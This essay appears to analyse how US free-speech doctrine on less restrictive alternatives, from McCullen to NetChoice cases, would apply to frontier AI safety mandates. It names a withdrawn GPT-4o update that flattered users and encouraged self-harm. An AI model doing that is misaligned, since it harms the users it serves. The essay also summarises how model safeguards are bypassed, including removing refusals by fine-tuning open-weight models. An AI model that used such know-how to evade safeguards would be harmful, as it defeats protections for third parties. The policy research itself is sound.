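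After choosing the looser test, the Supreme Court listed many things Massachusetts could have done instead. The same statute already made it a crime to knowingly block a clinic's entrance, and nobody had challenged that part. The state could have copied a federal law against obstructing or intimidating patients, as about a dozen other states had, or a New York City ban on following and harassing people within 15 feet of a clinic. Local ordinances already covered blocked driveways. Police could order a crowd blocking a door to disperse. Judges could issue injunctions against particular people who had caused trouble, leaving everyone else free to speak.

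Massachusetts replied, "We have tried other approaches, but they do not work." The Court did not believe this, because the state could not point to a single prosecution under its other laws in at least 17 years, and its most recent injunctions dated from the 1990s. The evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, where the police knew the regulars and the state had filmed what it considered violations. The Court saw no reason why officials who could gather enough evidence to persuade legislators could not also gather enough to prosecute.

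The state also argued that it is hard to prove someone blocked a door on purpose. The Court answered that an officer could order the person to move and see whether they did. It held that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier."

Regulators can draw some support from a precedent that the Supreme Court later distinguished. In 1992 the Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of polling places. Voter intimidation and election fraud are hard to detect, and state law generally kept police away from the polls, so punishing offenders afterwards would have missed much of the problem. Obstruction at a clinic, by contrast, happens in plain sight. Using a model to plan a biological attack seems closer to the polling-place case.

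### How both rules can be true

*Ward* allows the government to reject a less restrictive measure that would achieve its goal. This is consistent with *McCullen*, which requires the government to show that alternatives would fail, but only those that would burden *substantially* less speech.

Suppose a rule prevents 100 conversations to keep a doorway clear. If another rule would keep it equally clear while preventing 95, the first rule is still valid, and a judge who prefers the second is second-guessing the legislature. If the other rule would prevent only 5, the first rule prevents 95 conversations without making the doorway any clearer, which *Ward* forbids. A milder alternative is enough to invalidate a law under strict scrutiny, but under intermediate scrutiny it is evidence that the law burdens much more speech than necessary.

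The Court has not said in general how well the milder rule has to work, such as whether a rule that would keep the doorway clear on most days but not all has failed. The government probably has to show that a serious part of the problem would remain, and its case is much stronger if it can identify that part.

The government does not always have to try a measure before rejecting it. Congress had not tried subsidizing broadcasters before it passed the law in *Turner*. But the Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for not seriously using its existing tools and not showing that it had considered methods that worked elsewhere. A state defending a frontier AI safety mandate should therefore be able to explain what happened when it used its existing laws, or why they could not work, and what it learned from other jurisdictions.

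### How the filter argument lost in 2025

*Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors must prove their age with government identification or transactional records, such as mortgage or employment records. Sites that don't comply risk penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The trial judge followed the older cases, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filters instead. The Supreme Court upheld the law by 6 votes to 3.

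Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, argued that *Ashcroft* did not control the case because the laws in *Reno*, *Playboy* and *Ashcroft* had banned speech between adults, while Texas only required adults to prove their age first. The law in *Ashcroft* gave sites a defense if they checked ages, but Thomas reasoned that prosecutors could still charge a site that had done so. He also stressed how much internet access had changed since 1999, when two in five American households had it at home. By 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

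The Supreme Court's decisive step was to treat the burden on adults as incidental, like the burden on the man who burned his draft card. Children have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and the majority reasoned that a state's power to keep it from them includes the power to ask for proof of age. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected the filter argument in a few lines. It assumed that filters might be equally or more effective than the Texas law but said this would not matter, because Texas would protect children less well without the law and no substantial part of the burden failed to serve that goal.

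Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that strict scrutiny obviously applied because the law singled out websites by their content. She called the majority's reasoning circular because it found no direct burden on adults' rights by defining those rights to include the burden. She also disputed the claim that the older laws were bans, since *Playboy* concerned a law that only moved programs to late at night. She did not think strict scrutiny would necessarily invalidate the Texas law, and she allowed that Texas might be right that filters are far less effective than age checks. She objected that the majority let Texas ignore any better option without finding out whether one existed.

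Kagan's reading of precedent seems stronger, but the majority's view is now the law. That view may not help an AI regulator much. The majority relied on a category of speech that is protected for adults but not for children, and it agreed with Kagan that bans and burdens on fully protected speech receive the same level of scrutiny. A state would first have to show that a model's help with weapons falls into some unprotected category, such as aiding a crime, which is difficult if neither the developer nor most users intend a crime.

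*Paxton* also makes *McCullen* look weaker. Thomas's discussion of tailoring does not mention it, and the law survived even on the assumption that filters would work better, so the government can hardly be required to show that they would fail. The Court had given *McCullen* a narrower role five months earlier in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The challengers there proposed disclosure requirements, limits on sharing data, a negotiated security agreement and the procedure that the same law set for other foreign-controlled apps. The Court replied that the government has latitude in designing a solution and had not ignored milder approaches that had already proved effective. On that reading, a proposed alternative has little force under intermediate scrutiny unless it has a record of success.

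### What a model does and what it tells people

The level of scrutiny for an AI duty probably depends on whether the duty is based on what a model can do or on the content of its output. To decide whether a law was content neutral, the Supreme Court in *McCullen* asked whether officials would have to examine the content of a message to know if someone had broken the law. It added that a law is not neutral if it is concerned with the direct impact of speech on an audience.

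| Duty | What officials would look at | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a model's weights from theft | The developer's security | Intermediate at most |
| Withhold a model that can break into computer networks on its own | What happens to the networks | Intermediate |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities before release | Whether the developer ran suitable tests, many of which consist of reading output | Disputed |
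| Withhold a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon | What the model's answers tell the user | Strict |

A model that breaks into a power company's network sends commands to machines and does damage even if no human reads anything, much like burning a draft card. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen does harm only if somebody reads the explanation and acts on it. The state could reply that it cares about deaths, not ideas, and could measure the danger by how much better novices do in a laboratory with the model's help than without it. That would be a sensible test, but the help would still reach the novices as information.

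The Court has already rejected a similar reply. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that the ban on supporting terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Court applied a more demanding test because the challengers wanted to speak, and the ban applied to them depending on what they said. It covered advice that drew on specialized knowledge but not advice that drew only on general knowledge. California draws almost the same line by covering expert-level help with weapons but excluding information that is already public.

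That ban survived, but a state should not count on the same result. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court called it the only law ever to trigger and satisfy strict scrutiny in a free speech case. The Court did not count the Florida rule on judicial campaigns, because only four of the five justices who upheld that rule thought strict scrutiny applied. The Court also explained that the 2010 ruling deferred to the executive branch's view of the facts on national security and foreign affairs. A federal mandate might receive similar deference, but California would have a harder time claiming it.

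*Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026) gives courts another reason to apply strict scrutiny. Colorado forbids licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban, and a federal appeals court treated it as a regulation of professional conduct that incidentally burdened speech. The Supreme Court sided with Chiles and treated the ban, as applied to her conversations, as a regulation of speech. A state that calls a chatbot's weapons advice "assistance" is making an argument similar to Colorado's, and courts would probably treat its law as a regulation of speech too.

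The ruling is a limited guide to AI. Colorado let counselors support a minor's gender transition but not try to talk a minor out of one, so it took a side in a public debate. A rule against helping people build biological weapons does not take a side in that way. Chiles was also choosing her own words, while lawyers still disagree about whether anyone speaks through a model. The ruling makes strict scrutiny more likely for weapons advice, where *Humanitarian Law Project* already pointed toward it, but it has little bearing on duties about what a model does to computers or on the other duties in the table.

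### One duty under both tests

Suppose a state forbids developers from releasing a model that gives expert-level help with building a biological weapon until they add safeguards that reliably block such help. A developer sues and proposes that the state instead require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. That would make dangerous material harder to get without restricting anyone's speech.

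In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts to build a weapon that would otherwise succeed, DNA screening alone would stop 70 and the release rule alone would stop 50. If the two work independently, the release rule would also stop half of the 30 attempts that screening misses, so together they would stop 85.

Under strict scrutiny, the state loses because screening alone would stop 70 attempts, while the release rule alone would stop only 50. The state would also lose if the experts could not agree on which measure would stop more attempts.

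The state would probably win under intermediate scrutiny. Without the release rule, 15 more attempts would succeed, so the state would achieve its goal less effectively. Screening burdens far less speech, so under *McCullen* the state would have to explain why screening is not enough. It could answer that screening alone would leave 30 successful attempts, any one of which might kill thousands of people. If the experts disagreed about the figures, a reasonable estimate based on substantial evidence would be enough. But the state could well lose if it already had a screening law and had never enforced it, because Massachusetts lost *McCullen* on much the same facts.

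The state would also have to defend the breadth of its rule. A model that can help with a weapon can also write software and explain tax forms, and withholding it denies the public those uses too. A flat ban on such models would resemble the ban on handbills in *Ward*. The safeguards condition makes the rule much easier to defend, because a developer that can block the dangerous answers is allowed to release everything else.

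That defense is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Users can often remove the safeguards, so the rule might block the release of such a model altogether. The state would then have to show that no safeguard could withstand determined users' attempts to remove it, since one that did would leave the model's other capabilities available to the public.

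## Alternatives that courts have named against recent platform and AI laws

Since 2024, US judges have applied these tests to many state laws on social media and AI. The usual challenger is NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and X. It often asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. None of the seven rulings below concerns a frontier AI safety mandate, but they show which alternatives judges accept as less restrictive and how often judges compare an alternative with the law at all.

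| Law and date of ruling | Scrutiny | Milder alternative | State's evidence | Result and latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, election deepfakes (2025) | Strict | Fact-checking by users, AI tools, public education | AI robocalls imitating President Biden | Struck down |
| Arkansas Act 901, harmful platform design (December 2025) | Strict; intermediate for addiction | Enforcing an existing crime | Studies of harm, nothing on the alternative | Blocked; still in court in October 2026 |
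| Virginia SB 854, minors' time on social media (February 2026) | Strict | Parental controls, school phone limits, public education | Research on addiction and mental health | Blocked while the case continues |
| Ohio H.B. 33, parental consent under 16 (June 2026) | Strict, in the lead opinion | None accepted | Research on mental health, predators and contract terms | Challenge rejected |
| California SB 976, personalized feeds (August 2026) | None applied | Not compared | Not weighed | Injunction refused |
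| Minnesota HF 1606, AI "nudification" (September 2026) | None applied | Not compared | Not weighed against alternatives | Injunction refused; xAI appealed |
| Georgia SB 351, age checks and parental consent (October 2026) | None applied | Not compared | Not weighed | Challenge rejected |

For every law that lost, a judge had accepted at least one milder alternative. Of the four laws that survived, judges compared only Ohio's with milder alternatives. The companies challenging the other three lost before the judges reached that comparison.

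### Parental controls, education and counter-speech

Virginia's law limited the time minors could spend on social media and required platforms to check users' ages. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles blocked it on February 27, 2026, finding that it was content-based and not the least restrictive option, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*. The state had evidence that social media can be addictive and that heavy use is associated with anxiety, depression and self-harm. But DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) explains that the age checks also burdened adults and that the judge saw other options: parental controls that platforms already offered, smartphone restrictions in schools, and public education to make parents more aware. These options are close to the well-publicized opt-out in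 *Playboy*.

Ohio won with similar evidence in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Its law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account on many social platforms. Judge Clay's lead opinion relied on the same US Surgeon General's warning that the Virginia court had noted. Ohio also had research on adults who groom children online and on the terms children accept when they sign up. Facebook's terms, for example, disclaim all liability and let Meta use a child's name and picture alongside ads.

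The states' different results therefore had little to do with proof of harm. Clay described the harm as children's *unsupervised* use of platforms and acceptance of their terms, which made parental consent almost the only remedy that fit. He called consent a "marginal burden" that precisely targets the problem, as quoted in JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors*. This reasoning is vulnerable because parental controls already let a worried parent supervise a child, so the consent rule mainly adds protection for children whose parents do nothing. The Supreme Court found that interest too weak in *Playboy*. The reasoning is also Clay's alone, since Judge Batchelder agreed only with the result and Judge Ritz dissented. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the decision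 an unusual setback for NetChoice.

Losses on appeal have become more common for NetChoice. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reports that in March the Ninth Circuit overturned large parts of an injunction against a California law on children's data. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that the Eleventh Circuit has let Florida enforce its limits on children's accounts. But NetChoice can still win on appeal. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reports that in late August an appeals court revived its effort to block a parental-consent law in Tennessee.

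The alternatives to California's deepfake law were also aimed at the audience. AB 2839 banned materially deceptive AI-generated audio and video about elections if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in the result. *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (Lyons, 2025) recounts how the satirical site the Babylon Bee and others defeated the law. The court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections but thought people could answer false videos with more speech. X's community notes already let users attach corrections to posts, AI tools such as Grok could help check claims, and California could pay for educational campaigns or set up committees to rebut disinformation.

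The California law let anyone who received a deceptive video sue, even if they were not the candidate it depicted. To soften the law, California exempted parody that carried a disclaimer. The court held that the disclaimer requirement was itself unconstitutional, partly because the label could fill a phone's whole screen and "would kill the joke." A legislature that chooses a milder measure therefore still has to check how much it burdens speakers.

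Corrections are a plausible remedy for a fake video because the harm comes from people believing it, but they would not reduce the danger of accurate instructions for making a pathogen.

### Arkansas and the crime it already had

Arkansas's Act 901 made a platform liable for using any design, algorithm or feature that it knew, or should have known, would cause a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Another provision penalized platforms that knowingly and willfully connected children under 16 with content promoting suicide or self-harm, if a child then attempted suicide. Judge Timothy Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas barred state officials from enforcing the act against NetChoice's members in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

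Arkansas argued that a law that targets results is content-neutral. Brooks disagreed, because platforms know that certain content tends to produce certain results. If a user searches YouTube for how to tie a noose, YouTube should probably know that recommending more videos about nooses could lead to a suicide attempt. The act would make YouTube treat that search differently from a search for cat videos. In *Denying Everyone's Access to Lawful Speech to Protect a Vulnerable Few*, Calvert (2026) concludes that lawmakers can't always escape strict scrutiny by targeting results. The ban on unreasonably risky models in the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act would have faced the same objection wherever the risk came from what a model tells people.

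As an alternative to the suicide provision, NetChoice proposed that Arkansas enforce its existing criminal ban on encouraging another person's suicide. This may be less effective, since a prosecutor would presumably have to go after whoever posted the content, and a conviction would not stop an algorithm from recommending similar posts by other people. But the state did not argue this or offer evidence for it, so it lost the comparison. It had filed plenty of evidence of harm, including Meta's finding that Instagram made 32% of teenage girls feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies, but none of it helped show that prosecutions would be less effective.

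The addiction provision failed even under intermediate scrutiny. It barred a platform from offering an algorithm to anyone if the platform should have known the algorithm would addict some users, and Brooks thought this denied too much to everyone else. He suggested that letting users opt in to addictive features would burden speech less than banning those features. He also thought the state could probably ban infinite scroll, since a button to load more posts gives users the same speech with a natural place to stop.

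NetChoice was still arguing against the Arkansas laws in court on October 20, 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

### How *Moody* made whole statutes harder to attack

A plaintiff bringing a facial challenge asks a court to strike down a law entirely, while one bringing an as-applied challenge asks only that the state not enforce it against a particular company or activity. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court largely sided with the platforms on their main feeds, but it sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered little beyond those feeds. The laws might also have covered Gmail, Etsy and Venmo, and nobody had worked out whether those applications were constitutional.

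After *Moody*, a court must first establish which companies and activities a law covers. It can then strike down the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. This takes a lot of evidence. Masnick and Gellis report in *facial challenge* that Judge Robert Hinkle first blocked the Florida law in 2021 and, five years later, refused to decide the case without a trial.

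NetChoice lost in Georgia because it lacked that evidence. The state's law requires platforms to check every user's age, get a parent's consent for accounts held by children under 16, and limit the personal data used to show those children advertisements. According to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), NetChoice named some well-known services that the law covered but did not even list all of its own affected members. The judges said they could not weigh the law's constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones, so they did not consider whether parental controls would have been enough.

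*Moody* also makes it harder to invalidate a whole statute by pointing to one less restrictive alternative. Parental controls might replace Georgia's consent rule, but they would not obviously replace its limits on advertising data. A developer challenging all of SB 53 would face the same problem. For example, prosecuting people who misuse models is no substitute for requiring developers to report a model that deceives them, because there may be no one to prosecute.

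This obstacle can be overcome. Brooks reviewed Act 901's applications himself and found several that were probably constitutional, such as limits on appearance-altering filters and on "delete account" buttons that are hard to find. He still concluded that the act covered too much protected speech. Arkansas had made that conclusion easier to reach by offering only two examples of constitutional applications, one of which the act did not cover.

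### California's personalized feeds

California's SB 976 bars platforms from knowingly giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Even with consent, the default limit is an hour a day. NetChoice argued in *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that the law was not the least restrictive option because parents already had many tools for overseeing their children online.

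No court has compared those tools with the feed rules. Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules in 2024 because NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds they covered were expressive. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2025 and also held that NetChoice could not bring as-applied challenges for its members, because each company's algorithm was different and the companies would have to take part themselves. In the same ruling, it found that a separate requirement to make minors' accounts private by default passed intermediate scrutiny, as JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reports.

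Meta, TikTok and Google then sued in their own names, and in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied them preliminary injunctions (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Judge Davila accepted that a platform expresses a view when it writes rules against hate speech and removes posts that break them. He thought a personalized feed was different because it only reflects users' apparent interests back to them, as when it shows cat videos to someone who seems to like cats. In the Ninth Circuit, the government has to justify a law only after the challenger has made a plausible claim that it restricts speech. The companies failed at that step, though Davila noted that more evidence could change the outcome.

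A state could use this reasoning against an AI developer, which also sets general goals and leaves the system to work out each response. But a language model writes new sentences rather than arranging other people's videos as a feed does. The developer's rules about what its model refuses to discuss also look like the content rules that Davila considered expressive.

Davila also rejected the argument that the law violated young users' right to receive information. They could still search for the same videos, whereas the viewers in *Playboy* had no other way to watch the channels during the day. An order to withhold an AI model is more like *Playboy* on this point, because nobody can get the model's answers by searching elsewhere. A duty to test the model and report the results does not restrict users' access.

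The Ninth Circuit's ruling on who may sue could matter even more for frontier mandates. If a challenge depends on how a particular company tests and trains its models, a trade group may need a developer to join the case. Developers that supported the law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Illinois, may refuse.

### xAI's cases in Minnesota and Colorado

Minnesota's HF 1606 bans AI tools that add realistic nudity to a picture of a person. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the penalty is $500,000 for each access, download or use. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image editor, sued on July 27, 2026, nearly three months after the law was signed and five days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31, reasoning that xAI's delay in suing suggested the harm was not immediate.

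The court also refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court cited the delay and found no irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo, but did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance between the two sides heavily favored the state. xAI appealed the same day.

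The obvious less restrictive alternative to Minnesota's ban is a narrower version of the same law. Techdirt objects that the ban is not limited to images made without consent, so it could apply to someone editing a photo of themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court had already explained what a law on sharing intimate images needed to survive strict scrutiny. The ACLU of Minnesota, which supported an earlier version of the bill, said the final version did not strike the right balance. xAI might have a strong argument that the law is not narrowly tailored, but the court hasn't considered it yet.

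In Arkansas, by contrast, Brooks followed the usual rule that losing speech rights even briefly is irreparable harm, so a company likely to win on speech grounds usually gets a preliminary injunction. Both states are in the Eighth Circuit, which may now have to decide how much a delay in seeking an injunction matters. A company that asked for a preliminary injunction against SB 53 now would have to explain why it had complied for most of a year. The delay would not stop it from winning at the end of the case, but without an injunction the law's duties would apply until then.

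xAI's suit over Colorado's since-repealed discrimination law produced even less guidance, because the case paused before any judge ruled on the speech claims. Nobody had to decide whether, for example, enforcing existing discrimination law would have been enough.

### What frontier safety duties have in common with these laws

The alternatives courts name most often, parental controls and public education, help people protect themselves from what they see or hear. They make sense for most of these laws, which protect the audience, but a frontier mandate mainly protects people who never see a model's output. Minnesota's law is the closest comparison, since the person in a fake nude image is usually not the person using the tool, and no setting on the victim's phone would prevent someone from making the image.

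The alternative in the Arkansas case, enforcing an existing criminal law, applies more easily to frontier AI mandates. A developer could point to the laws against building biological weapons or breaking into computers, just as NetChoice pointed to the law against encouraging suicide. The state would need to respond with evidence about the cases that prosecutors would miss, not just more evidence of how terrible a pandemic would be.

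Some frontier duties also share Act 901's main defect. Brooks objected to denying a feature to all users because it might harm a few, and a duty to withhold a model denies it to everyone because a few people might misuse it. The possible harm from misuse is far greater, but most of the lost speech would still be harmless. Duties to test a model, secure its weights or report incidents largely avoid this problem because they do not keep lawful speech from anyone. A state still should not rely only on how light these duties are, because Brooks, in a ruling on another Arkansas law quoted by NetChoice, condemned small burdens on large amounts of speech "for no appreciable benefit."

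A duty of care is also open to a vagueness challenge. Brooks found Act 901's "should have known" standard unconstitutionally vague because a platform's liability depended on how some unknown user might react. A frontier developer held to a general standard of reasonable care could make a similar argument about unknown misusers, especially if the law did not specify any tests or precautions. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves.

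Brooks also faulted Arkansas for not regulating similar content elsewhere. Netflix could keep showing a series that depicts a suicide, while YouTube risked liability for clips from it. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information partly avoids this problem. The law's revenue threshold is harder to defend, because a well-funded startup with almost no revenue could train a model as dangerous as any of Google's and escape the heavier duties.

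## User-side filtering and harms to third parties

Filters have a better record in court than almost any other less restrictive alternative, so a developer challenging a frontier AI safety mandate may well propose them. But user-side filtering blocks unwanted material at the receiver's end, so it protects only people who want protection, and a user who wants a model's help in hurting someone else will leave the filter off.

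### Who controls the switch

The cable companies in *Playboy* could block a channel in one house without affecting the house next door. The majority called this the key difference between cable and broadcasting, because it let the government support parents without restricting what willing viewers could watch. The government had also disclaimed any interest in keeping the channels from children whose parents consented. Most of the children Congress wanted to protect therefore lived with somebody who could have the channel blocked and had a reason to do so.

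The majority expected even more of adults, who can avert their eyes from speech that offends them. A law whose only benefit is to spare listeners' feelings therefore generally fails, even when no less restrictive alternative exists. But people cannot protect themselves from an engineered virus by looking away. Someone who catches one suffers a third-party harm, meaning harm to a person who neither uses the AI system nor receives its output.

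In *Ashcroft*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that COPA presumed parents "lack the ability, not the will" to monitor what their children see. A filter gives them that ability, and under *Playboy*, courts should not presume that well-informed parents will fail to act. This reasoning does not extend to someone planning an attack, who can already run a filter but has no wish to, however well informed.

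The older cases contain a small version of this problem. Cindy Omlin locked the adult channels on her remote control, but her eleven-year-old son saw signal bleed at a friend's slumber party. When someone misuses an AI model to attack other people, every victim, like the boy, depends on a filter that someone else controls.

A state could support this point with Anthropic's report on misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026, which Ortutay (2026) describes in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. The people responsible ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, none of whom would have chosen to use a filter. The report is better evidence of what some users want than of how much damage they would have done.

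### Four places to put a filter

A filter can run somewhere other than the user's device. The table covers filters meant to block help with weapons or hacking. SB 53 does not require a filter at any of the points in the table, but a large developer that promises one in its published safety framework must keep that promise.

| Where the filter sits | Who chooses to have it now | Who can remove it | What a legal requirement would amount to |
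|---|---|---|---|
| The user's device | The user or a parent | The user or a parent | A rule that misusers would ignore |
| The business deploying the model | That business | That business | A mandate on many businesses |
| The developer's servers | The developer | The developer, though users may get around it | A frontier mandate, but milder than withholding the model |
| The model's training | The developer | Partly, anyone who can retrain the model | A mandate about what a model may learn |

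A business that builds on someone else's model, such as a bank with a customer service chatbot, has little reason to answer questions about pathogens and can block them. But someone who wants to misuse the model can go to another business or to the developer's own chatbot. To close that gap, a state would have to regulate every business that offers a capable model, which would be hard to call less restrictive than a law covering only the largest developers. Filters are more promising when a business's own AI agent malfunctions, because the business is likely to be the first victim and wants the protection.

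Filters on the developer's servers are much harder to avoid. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research aimed to change how easily the virus spreads and how well it evades immunity. Legitimate scientists also write grant applications, and Anthropic has added safeguards to its latest models that restrict biological research with possible weapons uses. A server filter therefore burdens some lawful inquiry, even if far less than withholding the whole model would.

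These filters also sometimes fail. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Safeguards were improving and the figure is now a year old, so a state would need newer tests before relying on that figure in court.

A developer could still propose a mandatory server filter as an alternative to a heavier duty. An alternative can itself be a legal mandate, like the opt-out in *Playboy*, as long as it burdens less speech. A developer challenging a pre-deployment approval requirement could argue that a filter mandate would let it release its model immediately and block only the dangerous answers. The state would then have to show what approval adds, perhaps by proving that officials would catch models whose filters are easy to evade.

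The comparison with *Playboy* is weaker if the developer is challenging the filter requirement itself. The opt-out in that case let each household choose, while a compulsory server filter overrides every user's choice. Unlike the filters in *Ashcroft*, it also blocks material at the source. And because the filter examines what people ask and what the model answers, a court would probably treat a law requiring it as content-based.

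A rule about training data would intrude further because it would limit what a developer's model may learn, and Barthold counts the choice of training data among a developer's protected editorial decisions. It would be odd for a challenger to present such a rule as a victory for free speech, even if the challenger preferred it to a ban on releasing the model.

### When anyone can download the model

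A user can run an open-weight model at home without relying on the developer's servers or on a business that offers the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such a user can trivially disable any filter outside the model. The only remaining protection is whatever the developer built in during training.

Built-in safeguards are often weak. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can reverse this with further training, called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the process burdensome.

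Developers also can't recall a flawed open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testing found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

The most encouraging research is on filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. A more selective filter, which used a second program to review flagged documents, needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

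They then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of relevant text, whereas existing safeguards added after training typically failed within several hundred steps. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

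It is also unclear how well the method carries over to frontier models. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers measured their knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss. More generally, *A Few Steps Further* (2026) warns that the attacker alone decides how long to keep fine-tuning, so a defense can look durable because the test attack was too weak.

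The Chinese developer Moonshot has tried something similar with a much larger model. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. This may be harder than filtering biology data, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list such closely intertwined abilities as an open problem.

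Moonshot's filter was also voluntary. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," a limit that could rise whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

Outsiders can test whether such a filter worked. In July, British and American government institutes assessed the cyber capabilities of the earlier Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Training filters are therefore a poor substitute for a duty to test models, because nobody knows how well a filter worked until someone tests the model.

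Filtering training data is a more serious alternative to a ban on releasing open weights. It costs little, and the public still gets a model that can do almost everything except the harmful tasks the filtering targets. The state could answer that a withheld model gives attackers no help, whereas a filtered one can still use information they supply. That answer would be strong if the model were well ahead of its open competitors, but much weaker if attackers could download an equally capable foreign model.

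The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a developer that perfectly filters a dangerous ability on its own servers protects the public from it for less than a year, unless the developers of open models also find a way to keep it out of their models.

### When the harm falls on the user

Some AI harms fit the older precedents. A companion chatbot, which imitates a friend or partner, may encourage a lonely teenager to hurt himself. The person harmed is then the one who receives the speech, and a parent who knows about the chatbot has good reason to restrict it.

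Barthold applies the filter argument to companion chatbots. A Florida bill would have required a parent's consent before a minor could use one, and a federal bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using them. He relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling or renting violent video games to minors. He argues that states should instead encourage controls that parents can adjust to a child's age and maturity. He thinks promoting such controls is constitutionally safer than requiring them, partly because teenagers have their own speech rights.

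He makes a similar argument about California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. He reads the law as also pushing companies to end the conversation. He suggests requiring the referral but letting the chatbot continue, which would still be a mandate but would stop less speech.

Parental controls can't address every case of harm to users. A parent may not know that a child uses a chatbot, though *Playboy* suggests that the government should first try telling parents about the risk. An adult in a crisis may have nobody else to manage the filter, and may want it off when it would help most.

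These cases have little to do with the harms that frontier laws address. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, excludes separate suicides, however many occur. A state defending such a law should probably leave companion chatbots out of its argument. If it relied on teenage suicides to justify testing models for weapons knowledge, challengers could reply that parental controls address those deaths better.

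### Filters at the target

A developer could make a stronger argument by conceding that attackers won't filter themselves and proposing to filter what they need for an attack or protect their targets. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order, and a hospital can repair the flaw a hacker hopes to exploit. Like the parents in *Ashcroft*, both usually want to act and can do so without restricting what anyone reads.

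DNA suppliers have shown some of this willingness. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how screening began as a voluntary industry practice and finds that the industry supports making it law. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

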